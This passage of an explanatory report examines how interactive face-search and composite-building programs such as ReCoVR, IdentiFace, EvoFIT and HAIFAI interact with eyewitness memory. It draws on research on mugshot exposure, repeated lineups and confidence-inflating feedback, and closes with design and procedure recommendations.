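Over five turns, the weights run from 1/15 for the oldest to 5/15 for the newest, so an early misunderstanding gradually loses its influence.

The researchers compared ReCoVR with three earlier systems, which they adapted to the task and gave the same starting search. IVR adds the user's answers to the query, Merlin blends them into the query's embedding, and UMIVR estimates how uncertain the search still is. The table shows how often the target had reached first place in 2,556 searches.

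| System | Start | After 1 turn | After 3 turns | After 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin | 54.3% | 60.8% | 64.6% | 65.8% |
| IVR | 54.3% | 66.6% | 72.0% | 73.5% |
| UMIVR | 54.3% | 67.1% | 72.9% | 75.0% |
| ReCoVR | 54.3% | 74.3% | 84.4% | 90.2% |

UMIVR failed to improve the target's rank in 54% of turns, and it improved the rank on the next turn after only 30% of those failures. ReCoVR failed in 20% of turns and improved the rank on the next turn after 88% of them. About half of ReCoVR's final lead over UMIVR seems to come from the rule about ranks. Adding that rule to UMIVR raised its final score from 75.0% to 83.2%, and removing it from ReCoVR lowered ReCoVR's score to 83.3%.

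Part of this gain came from avoiding repetition. In 77% of searches, the target was among the top five clips in the first list, so a user who went down that list rejecting one clip at a time would have found it within four turns. UMIVR had reached only 74.1% by then, because it showed the same clip again after 71% of replies. ReCoVR had reached 87.7%, so it did much more than move down the first list.

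Another vision-language model played the user in these tests. It knew the target and ended the search only when that exact clip ranked first. Whenever it gave feedback, the clip on the screen was always wrong, so moving that clip down could do no harm. A real witness might hesitate over the right man, and the program would then push him down the list. Five people also tried ReCoVR on 100 searches of up to three turns. The share of targets ranked first rose from 43% to 76%, close to the simulated user's 79%, but these people could see the target clip throughout.

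ReCoVR doesn't prevent the human route to lock-in. A witness who mistakenly comes to believe that a man is the one she saw doesn't reject him, and the search ends once she accepts a result. ReCoVR can also fail in the machine route. In one search, the reference clip showed a man indoors and the target was a blonde woman outdoors. The text search ranked the target first, but the clip search ranked it 168th, and the merged list ranked it 22nd. The extra reasoning made each turn take 4.4 seconds, compared with 2.8 for UMIVR, but this difference is small compared with the time a person needs to reply.

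### When the target is not in the gallery

Every test of PicHunter, ReCoVR, and Ferecatu and Geman's program included a target. In a police search, the target may be absent, but programs like these will still rank someone first.

Suppose that a gallery has 1,000 faces and there is an even chance that the culprit is among them. Suppose also that if he is there, the witness's choices always bring him to the top. If he is absent, there is some chance, q, that the gallery contains a lookalike who attracts the same choices and produces an equally convincing result. Otherwise, her choices scatter and nobody stands out. When the search does end with a convincing leader, Bayes' rule gives the probability that he is the culprit:

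0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5q) = 1 / (1 + q)

If q is 20%, the leader is the culprit with probability 83%. If q is 80%, that probability is 56%. If q is 100%, it is 50%, the same as before the search, so the search has provided no evidence about whether the culprit is in the gallery.

| Chance of an equally convincing lookalike, if the culprit is absent | Leader is the culprit, if he had a 50% chance of being in the gallery | Leader is the culprit, if he had a 10% chance |
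|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 36% |
| 80% | 56% | 12% |
| 100% | 50% | 10% |

A program that ignores the possibility of absence could report near certainty in every one of these cases.

These assumptions favour the search. If a culprit who is present comes top only 70% of the time, the 83% falls to 78% at best, and lower if a lookalike sometimes beats him. The formula doesn't include the size of the gallery, but a larger gallery raises q because it has more chances of containing a lookalike. If q is 20% with 1,000 faces and each face is equally likely to be a lookalike, q rises to about 89% with 10,000. The leader's probability then drops from 83% to 53%, unless the larger gallery is also more likely to include the culprit. With the shop worker's 60,000 photographs, an equally convincing lookalike is almost certain.

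To allow for absence, a designer can add a candidate, "not in the gallery", with its own starting probability. This candidate also needs an answer model, and the easiest one, random choice, can make the program favour a lookalike. Suppose that each screen shows two faces, and the program assumes that a witness whose target is absent picks either with probability 0.5. If a gallery face fits all the witness's choices, the program gives each choice a probability of 0.7 on the assumption that this face is the target. In the example above, that face starts at 0.05% and absence at 50%, but after 21 consistent choices the face is more probable than absence. This happens even if the face is only a lookalike, because the program doesn't allow for a witness who consistently picks faces that resemble an absent target.

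A user looking for a man who is not in the gallery would choose faces that resemble him. A better model therefore takes a large sample of faces from outside the gallery and averages the chance that each would have led to her choices. If her choices fit many of these faces as well as they fit the leading candidate in the gallery, "not in the gallery" keeps its share of the probability.

### Refusals, undo and the decision to stop

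A "none of these" button lets the witness reject a screen, but in the first PicHunter, choosing nothing left every probability unchanged. It would be more useful to lower the probabilities of candidates that resemble the rejected faces and make the next screen more varied. The program shouldn't give a single refusal too much weight, because a refusal partly reflects how strict the person is. When Cox and colleagues studied three people's choices, the main difference between them was how often they chose nothing, and without those trials their behaviour was strikingly similar. Refusals become better evidence that the target is absent from the gallery when the witness has refused a series of screens that together cover it.

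PicHunter's users selected similar images and pressed "GO" to continue, and pressed "FOUND" only when they saw the target. An investigator might confuse these two answers, so the shop worker needs the same distinction. Her first four clicks indicated only who looked closest, and the detective shouldn't record any of them as an identification.

She also needs a way to take an answer back. PicHunter sets the probability of every image it has displayed to zero, so if she overlooks the right man once, the program rules him out for good. An undo button that only reverses the last multiplication can't restore him, because multiplying by zero can't be reversed. The program should instead save all its probabilities before each round, which takes about a quarter of a megabyte per round for 60,000 photographs. Undoing a choice doesn't make her forget the faces she has seen, so the log should still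 show which faces were on the screen when she made it.

Before the search begins, the operator should set a limit on the number of screens. This is safer than stopping when the program is 95% sure, because a program that overcounts repeated choices can reach 95% merely because the session went on long enough. A fixed limit also prevents the detective from extending the search when a promising face has appeared.

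The limit should be based on tests in which the target is known to be present. Ferecatu and Geman's users found what they wanted in fewer than five rounds in about half of their searches, and in fewer than ten in about 80%. If the chance that the target is present starts at 50%, it falls to about 33% after five rounds without success and about 17% after ten, assuming that nobody accepts a substitute. Any of about a hundred images would have satisfied those users, so a search for one man would need a longer limit, based on its own tests. *The Mug Shot Search* counted any search that needed more than 1,000 faces as a failure, on the grounds that few users would have the patience to continue.

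If the search reaches its limit without an identification, the program should report "no result" and leave the leading candidate's photograph off the final screen. A detective who sees the photograph will be tempted to treat that person as a suspect, although the search has established only that he was the most probable person in the gallery.

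## Asking a witness to choose from photographs

Restarting a search or undoing a choice can't erase a witness's memory of the faces she has seen and the ones she picked. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how that memory affects her later choices, mostly using mugshots, the photographs police keep of people they have arrested.

*The effects of repeated lineups and delay on eyewitness identification* (Lin, Strube and Roediger, 2019) describes a New York case that began much like the shop worker's. Detectives searched a database for black men between 5'8" and 6'1" whom police had arrested in any of three precincts. The witness looked through the results and identified the 31st man, St. Clair Steward. The detectives then put Steward in a lineup in which his was the only face the witness had seen before, and the witness picked him again. Steward spent two months in jail before DNA evidence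 cleared him.

The witness had identified Steward twice. The value of the second identification depends on how likely the witness was to repeat the first one even if it was wrong.

### Three experimental designs

In a typical experiment, witnesses see a staged or filmed crime, look through mugshots that don't include the culprit, and later view a lineup. Researchers use three designs, which differ in whether a face from the mugshots reappears in the lineup.

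| Design | Mugshot face that returns in the lineup | What extra errors would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | None | Looking at other faces has weakened the memory of the culprit |
| Transference | One that the witness saw but didn't pick | The witness recognises the face but is wrong about where she saw it |
| Commitment | The one that the witness picked | The witness is repeating her choice |

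A witness who picked a face has also seen it, so researchers can't use the commitment design alone to separate the effect of choosing from the effect of familiarity. They need the transference design for comparison.

Researchers can't randomly assign which witnesses pick which face. People who remember the culprit poorly, or who are readier to guess, probably make more wrong picks. Each witness also picks the face that best fits her memory of the culprit, so she might well pick it again at the lineup even if seeing the mugshots had no effect on her memory. Both choices may therefore come from the same original memory. The repeated choice still isn't new evidence, but it doesn't prove that the first choice influenced the second.

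### What the mugshot experiments found

In one of the early commitment experiments, in 1980, Gorenstein and Ellsworth showed witnesses a lineup containing both the culprit and the innocent person they had picked from mugshots. According to Kruisselbrink (2022), in *The Impact of Social Media Exposure on Eyewitness Identification*, these witnesses identified the culprit less often than control witnesses did and more often chose the innocent person.

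Brigham and Cairns (1988), in *Effect of Mugshot Inspections on Eyewitness Identification Accuracy*, came closer to separating the effect of looking at photographs from the effect of choosing one. Their witnesses watched a videotape of a staged assault. Some then searched 18 mugshots for the attacker, who wasn't pictured. Others rated the same photographs for attractiveness, and the rest saw no photographs. Two days later, everyone tried to pick the attacker from a six-person lineup. If a witness had picked a mugshot, the lineup included the person in it.

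| Task between the assault and the lineup | Accuracy at the lineup |
|---|---|
| No photographs | 69% |
| Rating 18 faces for attractiveness | 64% |
| Searching the same 18 faces for the attacker | 33% |

Looking at the faces reduced the raters' accuracy only slightly, if at all, but searching them for the attacker halved accuracy. Some of that drop may have come from a harder lineup, since it included a face the witness had already mistaken for the attacker's.

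Brigham and Cairns also tested whether witnesses were more likely to repeat a mistaken choice if someone else had seen it. Kruisselbrink explains that some witnesses wrote down their choice and handed it to the experimenter, while others wrote it down and threw the card away. At the lineup, 78% of those who had handed in a mistaken choice repeated it, compared with 45% of those who had thrown theirs away. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that people repeat themselves to save face. The 45% is more interesting because those witnesses repeated a mistake they had never had to show anyone.

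Dysart, Lindsay and colleagues (2001), in *Mug shot exposure prior to lineup identification*, staged live crimes and tested all three designs. In their interference experiment, with 104 witnesses, people who had seen mugshots made about as many correct decisions as people who hadn't, whether or not the lineup contained the culprit. The experiment could have missed a fair amount of harm, because with 52 people in each group, the accuracy rates would have to differ by nearly 20 percentage points to be statistically significant. In a second experiment, with 132 witnesses, the commitment group made significantly more incorrect identifications than the controls. Witnesses in the transference group, who saw a familiar face they hadn't picked, made about as many false identifications as the controls.

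Memon and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2002. According to Kruisselbrink, witnesses who had picked nobody from the mugshots performed like people who had never seen any. But witnesses who had picked a mugshot and then viewed a lineup without that person were more likely than the others to choose a different innocent man whose mugshot they had seen. Familiarity may have misled them, or they may have been people who tend to choose someone.

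In 2006, Deffenbacher, Bornstein and Penrod combined the results of many experiments in a set of meta-analyses. Across 32 tests, seeing mugshots reduced correct decisions at the lineup and, to a greater extent, increased false identifications. Both effects depended substantially on whether the witness had picked someone from the mugshots. In experiments where no face from the mugshots appeared in the lineup, called the pure interference design, they found no significant harm to the witness's ability to identify the culprit.

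They also pooled 19 tests of transference. The effect was more than twice as large when the witness had seen the innocent person in mugshots as when the innocent person had been a bystander and the witness saw no mugshots afterward. So witnesses can wrongly identify a familiar face even if they haven't chosen it before, though Dysart and colleagues didn't detect this in their experiment.

The most useful result for someone designing a search program is that viewing other faces did little measurable harm when none of them reappeared, while choosing a face and then seeing it again did a great deal of harm. This partly answers the worry that a long search will impair the witness's memory. A varied first screen of several dozen faces is probably safer than a short search that keeps showing her the face she chose.

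The comparison with an interactive search is inexact. The mugshot witnesses were trying to identify the culprit, whereas the shop worker was pointing to the closest of six faces, which may commit her less. But she made four choices instead of one, and after each, the program showed her more faces like the one she had chosen.

### Does the memory change?

Psychologists disagree about why witnesses repeat their mistakes. Seeing a face in a photograph may alter a witness's memory of the culprit, or that memory may survive while she confuses the man in the photograph with the man she saw at the crime. The cause may instead be social. Lin and colleagues note that a witness may worry that changing her answer will make her look unreliable, or may take seeing the same man's face again as a hint that police suspect him.

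Researchers can test whether the original memory survives by leaving the misleading item out of the final test. Kruisselbrink describes how McCloskey and Zaragoza did this in 1985 with people who had received false information about an event. These people tended to choose the false item over the original, but when the choice was between the original and a new item, they chose the original as often as people who hadn't been misled. If the false item had replaced the original in memory, they should have chosen the original less often.

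In an experiment by Hinz and Pezdek that Lin and colleagues review, 76% of witnesses identified the culprit when all the fillers in the lineup were new, but only 42% did when one filler had appeared in an earlier lineup. Many witnesses evidently still remembered the culprit well enough to pick him when none of the fillers was familiar.

In *The repeated-suspect effect* (Quigley-McBride, 2020), participants watched a crime video and then viewed a fair lineup containing an innocent suspect, viewed a lineup biased towards him, or did a reading task. If the final lineup contained the same innocent suspect, those who had seen him in a fair lineup misidentified him more often than those who had done the reading task, and those who had seen the biased lineup did so more often still. If the final lineup contained the real culprit instead, all three groups were equally good at identifying him.

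The results of two experiments by Goodsell and colleagues, in 2009 and 2015, fit less well. They left the witness's earlier pick out of the lineup but included the culprit and a face the witness had seen in the mugshots but not chosen. The rate of correct identifications was still low. In the 2009 experiment, witnesses tended to reject the whole lineup, as if they were looking for the man they had picked before. Another possible explanation is that recalling a memory opens it to change. *Identification Performance During Quarantine by COVID-19 Pandemic* suggests that a lineup face resembling the culprit can trigger this process, so that parts of the wrong face enter the original memory.

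On balance, the evidence favours the view that the original memory survives but competes with newer ones. Quigley-McBride tried to separate the cognitive causes from the social ones by questioning participants afterwards, but used the answers only to speculate, since people have limited insight into why a face seems right. The detective doesn't need to know exactly how much each cause contributed, because the shop worker's repeated choice of number four isn't good evidence against him under any of these explanations. If her memory of the robber has survived, she may still recognise him in a later lineup of people whose photographs she hasn't seen.

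### Showing the same lineup twice

Police could try to avoid the problem by showing every face again instead of only the suspect's. No face would then be more familiar than the rest, and the suspect's return would not be a hint. Lin and colleagues tested this in two online experiments, completed by 591 and 883 people. Participants watched a 23-second film of a man stealing a laptop, with his face visible for four or five seconds. They viewed a six-person lineup either ten minutes or several days later, then saw the same six people in a new order after another one to five days. The thief was in the lineup for about half of the participants.

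The second lineup raised the share of people who picked someone from 59% to 71% in the first experiment and from 67% to 79% in the second, but it didn't raise the rate of correct identifications in either. Of those who had wrongly picked someone from a lineup that didn't include the target, 66% in the first experiment and 67% in the second picked the same person again.

Repetition was almost as common when the thief was missing from the lineup as when he was there. Among people who chose someone from a lineup containing the thief, 75% repeated their choice in the first experiment and 68% in the second. Learning that a witness had repeated her choice would therefore multiply the odds that the thief was in the lineup by only about 1.13 in the first experiment and 1.01 in the second. Correct choosers may have been more consistent than these figures suggest, since the figures include people who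 picked fillers from lineups containing the thief. Even so, a designer has good reason to start by giving repeated answers almost no weight as additional evidence.

Lin and colleagues also conclude that high confidence remains a useful sign of accuracy when police can't avoid a second lineup. In their experiments, accuracy among people who were at least 90% confident ranged from 86% to 96% at the first lineup and from 83% to 93% at the second, depending on the delays, and the differences were within the margin of error.

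That conclusion holds only if the lineup was fair. The target-absent lineups had no designated suspect, so the researchers divided the wrong picks by six, assuming that an innocent suspect would attract only one-sixth of them. An accuracy of 96% then corresponds to about 25 wrong picks for every 100 correct ones. If all 25 had landed on one innocent man who stood out from the fillers, accuracy would have been 80%. By the same calculation, an accuracy of 83% would have been about 45%. An innocent suspect can easily stand out if police found him because he resembles the culprit.

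### How feedback inflates confidence

People who repeated their choice in Lin and colleagues' experiments became no more confident. Their average confidence went from 56% to 57% in one experiment and from 55% to 53% in the other. Brigham and Cairns found that confidence fell as witnesses made further attempts. But Godfrey and Clark found that it rose among witnesses who chose the same suspect in a showup, where police present one person alone, and then in a lineup. Repeating a choice doesn't by itself reliably make a witness more confident, but a remark from the officer running the lineup does.

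Wells and Bradfield demonstrated this in 1998. In their procedure, a witness sees an event and makes an identification. The experimenter then either says nothing or says, "Good, you identified the suspect." Afterwards, the witness answers questions about how certain she was when she chose, how good her view had been, and how closely she had paid attention. The remark came too late to change any of these things.

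In *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses* (2006), Douglass and Steblay combined 20 tests involving more than 2,400 witnesses and found that confirming feedback had large effects on most measures, including how certain witnesses said they were, how good a view they reported and how much attention they said they had paid. The effects were smaller for factual questions, such as how long the culprit had been in sight, and when the feedback suggested that the witness was wrong. In a later meta-analysis, *The eyewitness post identification feedback effect 15 years later* (2014), Steblay, Wells and Douglass covered 7,000 participants in the United States, Canada, Europe and Australia and again found large effects of confirming feedback across laboratories and methods.

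The remark raised witnesses' ratings of their view by 0.58 standard deviations and of how closely they had paid attention by 0.48, according to slides on this research presented to the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average witness who heard the remark rated her view higher than about 72% of those who did not hear it rated theirs.

The case of Uriah Courtney shows how much a witness's confidence can grow between the first identification and the trial. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025) recounts that a 16-year-old girl fought off a man who had sexually assaulted her and later viewed a photo lineup. The officer running it knew which man was the suspect. She called Courtney's photograph "most similar", said she was "not sure" and put her confidence at 60%. The witnesses had described a man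 with a goatee, but only two of the five other men in the lineup had any facial hair. At trial she said she was sure and would never forget his face. Courtney served eight years of a life sentence before DNA testing excluded him and pointed to a man who lived near the crime scene.

A court can't easily undo this kind of inflation. In *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony* (Lebensfeld and Smalarz, 2023), 128 people watched the testimony of accurate and mistaken witnesses, some of whom had received confirming feedback. Under cross-examination, most witnesses admitted that the feedback might have influenced their memory. People who watched the cross-examination were still no better at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones.

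An interactive search can give a witness feedback even if nobody speaks. The shop worker's program gave her last choice a high score for similarity to her earlier ones. If she sees the score, she may take it as a sign that she is right. A new screen full of faces like the one she picked could have the same effect. The experiments tested remarks made by people, so it is uncertain how much a score on a screen would affect her, but there is no harm in hiding it.

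### Testing a suspect once

These findings led John Wixted, Gary Wells, Elizabeth Loftus and Brandon Garrett to propose in *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once* that police should not repeat an identification procedure with the same witness and suspect. The rule also covers the courtroom, where identifying the defendant is usually the witness's last test and often follows several others.

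They argue that the question "Do you see the person who stole the car?" reminds a witness of the crime and the culprit's face. She compares each face in the lineup with that memory, and the closest match becomes the candidate. Because she attends to the faces as she compares them, she also forms a detailed new memory of each one. At the next test, the suspect's face matches both this new memory and whatever she remembers of the culprit, and she may attribute the stronger match to having seen the face at the crime. Even a perfectly run lineup has this effect, so better lineups can't make a second test safe.

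Garrett examined 161 cases in which mistaken witnesses helped convict people whom DNA evidence later cleared. In about 57% of them, the witness recalled at trial an early problem with the identification. The witness had been unsure in 34 cases, had picked someone else or nobody in 64, and had not seen the culprit's face in 15. Some cases involved more than one of these problems.

Wixted published a larger analysis in 2025, which BBC Science Focus describes in *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted*. His team examined more than 900 exonerations and found a report of the first identification for 208. Only 18 of those witnesses had confidently picked the wrong person at first. The other 190 had rejected the lineup, picked a filler or identified the suspect hesitantly. This is strong evidence that the first test often gave warning signs. It doesn't show how often a confident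 first identification is wrong, because all of these cases ended in exoneration, and a court may be less likely to reopen a case in which the witness was always certain.

A first test can also count in a suspect's favour. In 2021, Charles Don Flores was on death row in Texas, largely because a witness had confidently identified him at his trial. She had failed to identify him in her first lineup, and her original description also suggested that he was not the man she saw. Wixted and colleagues (2021) argue that her evidence, properly understood, pointed towards innocence. *Eyewitness suspect identification* (2025) reports an emerging consensus that lineup responses can be strong evidence of innocence or guilt, depending on the conditions.

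One answer is a small sample of a witness's accuracy. *Individual differences in eyewitness accuracy across multiple lineups of faces* tested people on six lineups. Most people decided correctly on any given lineup, but most did not get all six right. The paper therefore proposes using several lineups and treating consistency as a measure of how well the witness knows the face. This could work if each answer were a fresh attempt to recognise the culprit. But people who chose wrongly in Lin and colleagues' study were consistent about two thirds of the time, so the method would need a way to distinguish familiarity with the culprit from familiarity with the earlier lineup.

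In Lin and colleagues' experiments, highly confident choices remained accurate in the second lineup, which is a better objection to the idea that a second test is worthless. But people mostly carried their confidence over from the first lineup. Among those who repeated a choice, the correlation between their two confidence ratings was 0.77 in one experiment and 0.82 in the other. The second rating adds very little if police recorded the first. Otherwise, it may be the best information left, although in a real case it may also reflect months of conversations and news reports.

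The rule has a drawback when the first test was poor, for example because police used a ten-year-old photograph of the suspect. A culprit might escape identification, and showing the witness a better photograph can't undo the effects of the first test. More testing may make matters worse. In Quigley-McBride's second experiment, two earlier lineups containing an innocent suspect led to more misidentifications than one did, particularly if one of the two was biased. Police therefore have good reason to delay the only test until they have a suitable photograph and proper fillers, though not for so long that the witness forgets the culprit.

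A witness's first identification test can also happen without the police. In the Canadian case *R. v. Mohamed*, which Kruisselbrink describes, a friend showed a witness to a street shooting some Facebook pictures of a possible suspect. The witness identified Mohamed from them and again in court, and no one held a formal lineup. In Kruisselbrink's experiment, people who had seen an innocent suspect on a social media page were more likely to pick him from a later lineup than people who had seen a book of mugshots or no photographs. They were no worse at identifying the real culprit. An officer should therefore ask what the witness has already looked up before preparing a lineup.

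An interactive search quickly uses up the chances for a first test of a witness's memory of a suspect. Once the program has shown her a face, a later lineup containing that person would be a second exposure. It was already too late for a first test of her memory of the man from her fourth screen. The detective can check the log of displayed faces to see which suspects he can still test with her.

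### Running the one test

The officer who runs the lineup should not know which person is the suspect. Psychologists call this double-blind administration, because neither the officer nor the witness has been told. An officer who knows can unintentionally reveal the suspect by leaning forward or asking the witness to take another look at number three. Small police forces may not have an uninvolved officer to spare. In the New Jersey jury instruction quoted in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, the alternative is that the officer doesn't see the photographs while the witness looks at them. The detective in the shop worker's case could have sat where he couldn't see the screen.

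The fillers should match the witness's description, as the National Academies' guide recommends, because that description comes from her memory of the crime. If she said the man had a goatee, every filler should have one. Police can show the photographs all at once or one at a time. Amendola (2026), in *Eyewitness Identification in Law Enforcement*, notes that 61% of US agencies show them one at a time, although later research found no advantage in this method and perhaps a slight advantage in showing them together.

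Before the witness looks at the photographs, the officer should tell her that the culprit may not be among them and that she doesn't have to choose anyone. The officer should not ask "Which of these is closest?" in an identification test, because it assumes that she will pick someone, though it is a reasonable question for steering a search.

As soon as the witness answers, and before anyone reacts, the officer should ask how sure she is and write down her exact words. Steblay, Wells and Douglass recommend videotaping this, along with her account of how well she saw the culprit and how much attention she paid. Experts used to regard confidence as a poor guide to accuracy, but *New insights on expert opinion about eyewitness memory research* (2024) found that they now see value in a first statement from a properly run lineup. Amendola reports that 84% of agencies collect confidence statements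 for photo lineups and 72% do so for showups, but more than half didn't know how strongly a witness's initial confidence predicts accuracy.

The record should show whether the witness identified the suspect, picked a filler or rejected all the photographs, and nobody should tell her whether she chose the suspect. If someone later tests her on the same suspect, the prosecutor should disclose both results and rely on the first. A second identification that agrees with the first adds no independent evidence, because it comes from the same witness. If she first rejected the photographs and later makes a confident identification, that is a reason to doubt the case.

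## Building a suspect's face with a witness and a generative model

When police have no suspect to put in a lineup, they may ask the witness to help build a picture of the culprit's face, called a facial composite, and then publish it or search a database with it. Older systems made the witness assemble the face from separate eyes, noses and mouths. Newer ones show whole faces and use the witness's choices to generate more. This is the same cycle of display, choice and update as in a photograph search, but with generated faces instead of photographs of real people. IdentiFace also shows the witness a real person's face while she is still building the composite.

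### Breeding a face

*EvoFIT* (Frowd, Hancock and Carson, 2004) describes a system that breeds new faces from the ones a witness picks. The researchers marked 240 points on each of 72 photographs of young white men and used principal components analysis, a statistical method, to find the main ways the faces differed. A list of numbers, some for shape and some for shading, can then describe any face, and a new list produces a new face.

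The first 18 faces are random. The witness chooses about six that look most like the culprit and says which is best. The program mixes the numbers that represent the chosen faces, replaces about a tenth of the values with random ones to keep some variety, and shows her the new faces. She goes on choosing until she accepts a likeness.

Two of the rules favour the face the witness liked best. It appears unchanged in the next set, and it gets twice as many chances to breed as any other. If she picked six faces, her favourite supplies about 29% of the next generation's parentage and each of the others about 14%. Frowd and colleagues chose these rules because they worked well in simulations, where a computer always picked the faces whose pixels were closest to the target's. Those simulations didn't include the commitment effect, which may lead a witness to pick her old favourite again. The program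 will then give that face extra weight a second time.

EFIT-V, a rival system, shows nine faces, and the witness usually picks one. Pike, Brace and colleagues (2019) explain in *Advances in Facial Composite Technology* that the next nine resemble her pick, and that the program gradually reduces the variation until the faces in the tenth set look much more alike than those in the first. Even someone who chose at random would probably end up with a screen of similar faces, so an operator shouldn't treat their similarity as a sign that the witness has found the right one. In *Does exposure to facial composites damage eyewitness memory?*, Sporer, Tredoux and colleagues (2020) raise the possibility that seeing many sets of increasingly similar faces also interferes with the original memory, though they cite no experiment that tested it.

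These systems give police leads. *'Co evolving' a new way to catch criminals* reports that 20% of the EvoFIT composites in a six-month trial in Lancashire led directly to a suspect, and that a year-long trial in Derbyshire had an arrest rate of 19.3%. *Catching even more offenders with EvoFIT facial composites* reports a higher figure from Humberside, where police used a later version in 35 investigations in 2010 and identified 21 suspects. All of these figures would include any innocent lookalikes among the suspects.

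### Ranking random faces

In *HAIFAI* (Strohm, Bâce and Bulling, 2024), a witness ranks six computer-generated faces by resemblance to the one she remembers, for up to 20 rounds. The faces match the target's sex and broad age group but are otherwise random, rather than bred from her earlier choices. At this stage, her rankings can affect how many rounds there are, but not which faces she sees.

A neural network then uses all her rankings together to predict the numbers that a face generator needs to draw the remembered face. The program stops early if another round hardly changes the prediction. The witness sees the reconstruction only after the ranking is over, and she can then adjust it with 24 sliders for features such as the width of the nose.

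Training the network took far more rankings than people could supply, so the researchers built a simulated user from real users' choices. When two people had memorised the same face and ranked the same six images against it, the average correlation between their rankings was only 0.267, which means they put any two images in the same order about 63% of the time. The researchers therefore added random noise to the simulated rankings, and this improved the network more than any other change they tested. Random noise is a fair model of an uncertain witness but a poor one of a witness whose memory has shifted towards a particular wrong face, because her errors will all favour that face.

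Twelve people then memorised a face and tried to reconstruct it without looking at it again. Each rated the result on a seven-point scale, first from memory and then with the real face beside it. The table compares their ratings with those for CG-GAN, an earlier system in which users breed faces and edit them extensively by hand.

| Reconstruction | Likeness, judged from memory | Likeness, judged beside the real face |
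|---|---|---|
| HAIFAI, ranking only | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| HAIFAI, after using the sliders | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| CG-GAN | 4.8 | 3.9 |

CG-GAN's users were the most satisfied with their faces when judging from memory, but those faces were the worst likenesses. Strohm and colleagues suggest that the users' memories had shifted towards the faces they were editing. HAIFAI's sliders may have had a similar but weaker effect. They raised the rating from memory by 0.4 but the side-by-side rating by only 0.1, and a software measure of similarity to the real face didn't change.

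With twelve participants, the drop between HAIFAI's last two ratings was not statistically significant. People may also overrate a picture because they have worked on it, even if their memory is intact. Nobody checked whether the participants could still recognise the original face. Under either explanation, a witness's satisfaction is weak evidence that the composite is accurate. In EvoFIT's first test, witnesses' estimates of likeness also did not correlate significantly with how often other people could name the composites.

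Eighteen other people compared the HAIFAI reconstructions with four real faces: the target and the three most similar people in two large photograph collections. They ranked the target first 60.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for reconstructions made without the sliders and 56.1% for CG-GAN. Guessing would have put the target first 25% of the time. The sliders added about one percentage point and took three more minutes. The target was always among the four faces, which Strohm and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the results.

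### One round of IdentiFace

Liu and colleagues designed IdentiFace for cases in which police have a witness and a very blurred picture of the culprit. Suppose the shop's camera recorded only a blurred image of the robber's face. The shop worker adds a rough sketch and a written description, and the program merges the blurred image and the sketch into one guide image. A diffusion model then generates a sharp face that fits the guide image and the description, starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Different noise would have produced a different face from the same evidence.

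Next, face-recognition software computes an embedding of the generated face and looks for the closest one in a police database:

retrieved person = the x in the database with the highest cosine similarity between F(x) and F(generated face)

Here F is the software that turns a face into an embedding. The program shows the shop worker the invented face and the real one, and she has three options. "Return" ends the session, "Keep" saves the face for further editing, and "Undo" repeats the round. To edit, she marks a region such as the eyes and describes what should be there. The program redraws mainly that region, searches the database again and shows her the result.

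Liu and colleagues include the retrieved face because they expect a concrete reference to help witnesses, who often can't say what needs changing. But a witness may copy features from that face. Suppose the robber isn't in the database and the first search returns a man with heavy eyelids. The witness doesn't remember the robber's eyelids well, but she can see this man's clearly in the photograph, so she marks the eyes and types "heavy eyelids". The generated face becomes more like his, so the next search ranks him first again with a higher similarity score, and she may conclude that she has remembered correctly.

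The software uses the witness's edited face in its next search, and the man it retrieves then influences her next edit. The software never copies his features into the generated face, so an auditor who examined only the code would miss this influence. The log would record the words "heavy eyelids" but not whether she remembered them from the shop or saw them on the screen.

A witness can press "Return" because she recognises the retrieved man or because she thinks the generated face is good enough. Either way, the program returns both faces, so a witness who meant only to approve the generated face also gives the detective a real person to investigate.

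The search always returns somebody, and a similarity threshold would not easily fix this. Liu and colleagues calculated that two photographs probably show the same person if one of their recognition programs gives them a similarity of at least 0.385. Even after editing, faces from their better model had an average similarity of about 0.33 to the right person. A threshold of 0.385 would therefore hide many correct results along with the wrong ones.

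### What the IdentiFace tests left out

In simulations, editing in rounds substantially improved recognition. With the better model, one of the recognition programs ranked the right person first for 66% of faces in one dataset before editing and 84% after. In a second dataset, the figure rose from 70% to 85%.

The simulated witness had advantages that no real witness has. The researchers produced its blurred image, sketch and description from a photograph of the right person. The simulated witness undid any edit that made the face less like the right person's, unless the search had ranked him first anyway, and it stopped once both recognition programs had found him. A wrong man on the screen could not mislead it. Editing raised the average similarity to the right person only from about 0.31 to 0.33, so some of the improvement probably came from having several attempts and a perfect judge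 of which to keep.

Eight volunteers then tried the system on six target faces, in 24 trials. The database held more than 18,000 faces and always included the target. The researchers let the volunteers see the target's photograph throughout, as a simple substitute for professional help in recalling a face. A trial succeeded as soon as either recognition program ranked the target first, and failed if neither did so within 20 minutes.

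Twenty of the 24 trials succeeded. All four failures were among the eight trials for two of the six faces. In the failed trials, the search kept returning the same wrong person for each target, whatever the volunteer changed.

In those failures, lock-in came through the machine route alone. The volunteers had the right face in front of them, so they could tell that the face on the screen was wrong, but they still couldn't get rid of it in the time they had. A witness working from memory would have less reason to reject the wrong face each time it came back. The detective might even take its repeated appearance as a sign that the search had found the right one.

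Because the target was always in the database and each trial ended when he ranked first, the researchers could not measure how often a user would accept someone else. They also never compared showing the retrieved person's photograph with hiding it. The simulated witness did not use that photograph as a reference, and the volunteers had a much better reference in the target's own photograph. The tests are reasonable evidence that the model can draw a recognisable face from good information, but they are no evidence that a witness remembers better with a stranger's photograph beside her composite.

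### Does building or seeing a composite harm memory?

Psychologists worried long before generative models that building a poor likeness would damage a witness's memory of the real face, but the evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. In *Does constructing a facial composite affect eyewitness memory?*, Tredoux, Sporer and colleagues (2021) combined 23 studies with 2,276 participants to compare people who had built a composite with people who hadn't. The table shows odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and below 1 means composite builders made the choice less often. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

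| Choice at the later lineup | All studies | Without two outlying results |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the culprit | 0.67 (0.41 to 1.11) | 1.01 (0.73 to 1.40) |
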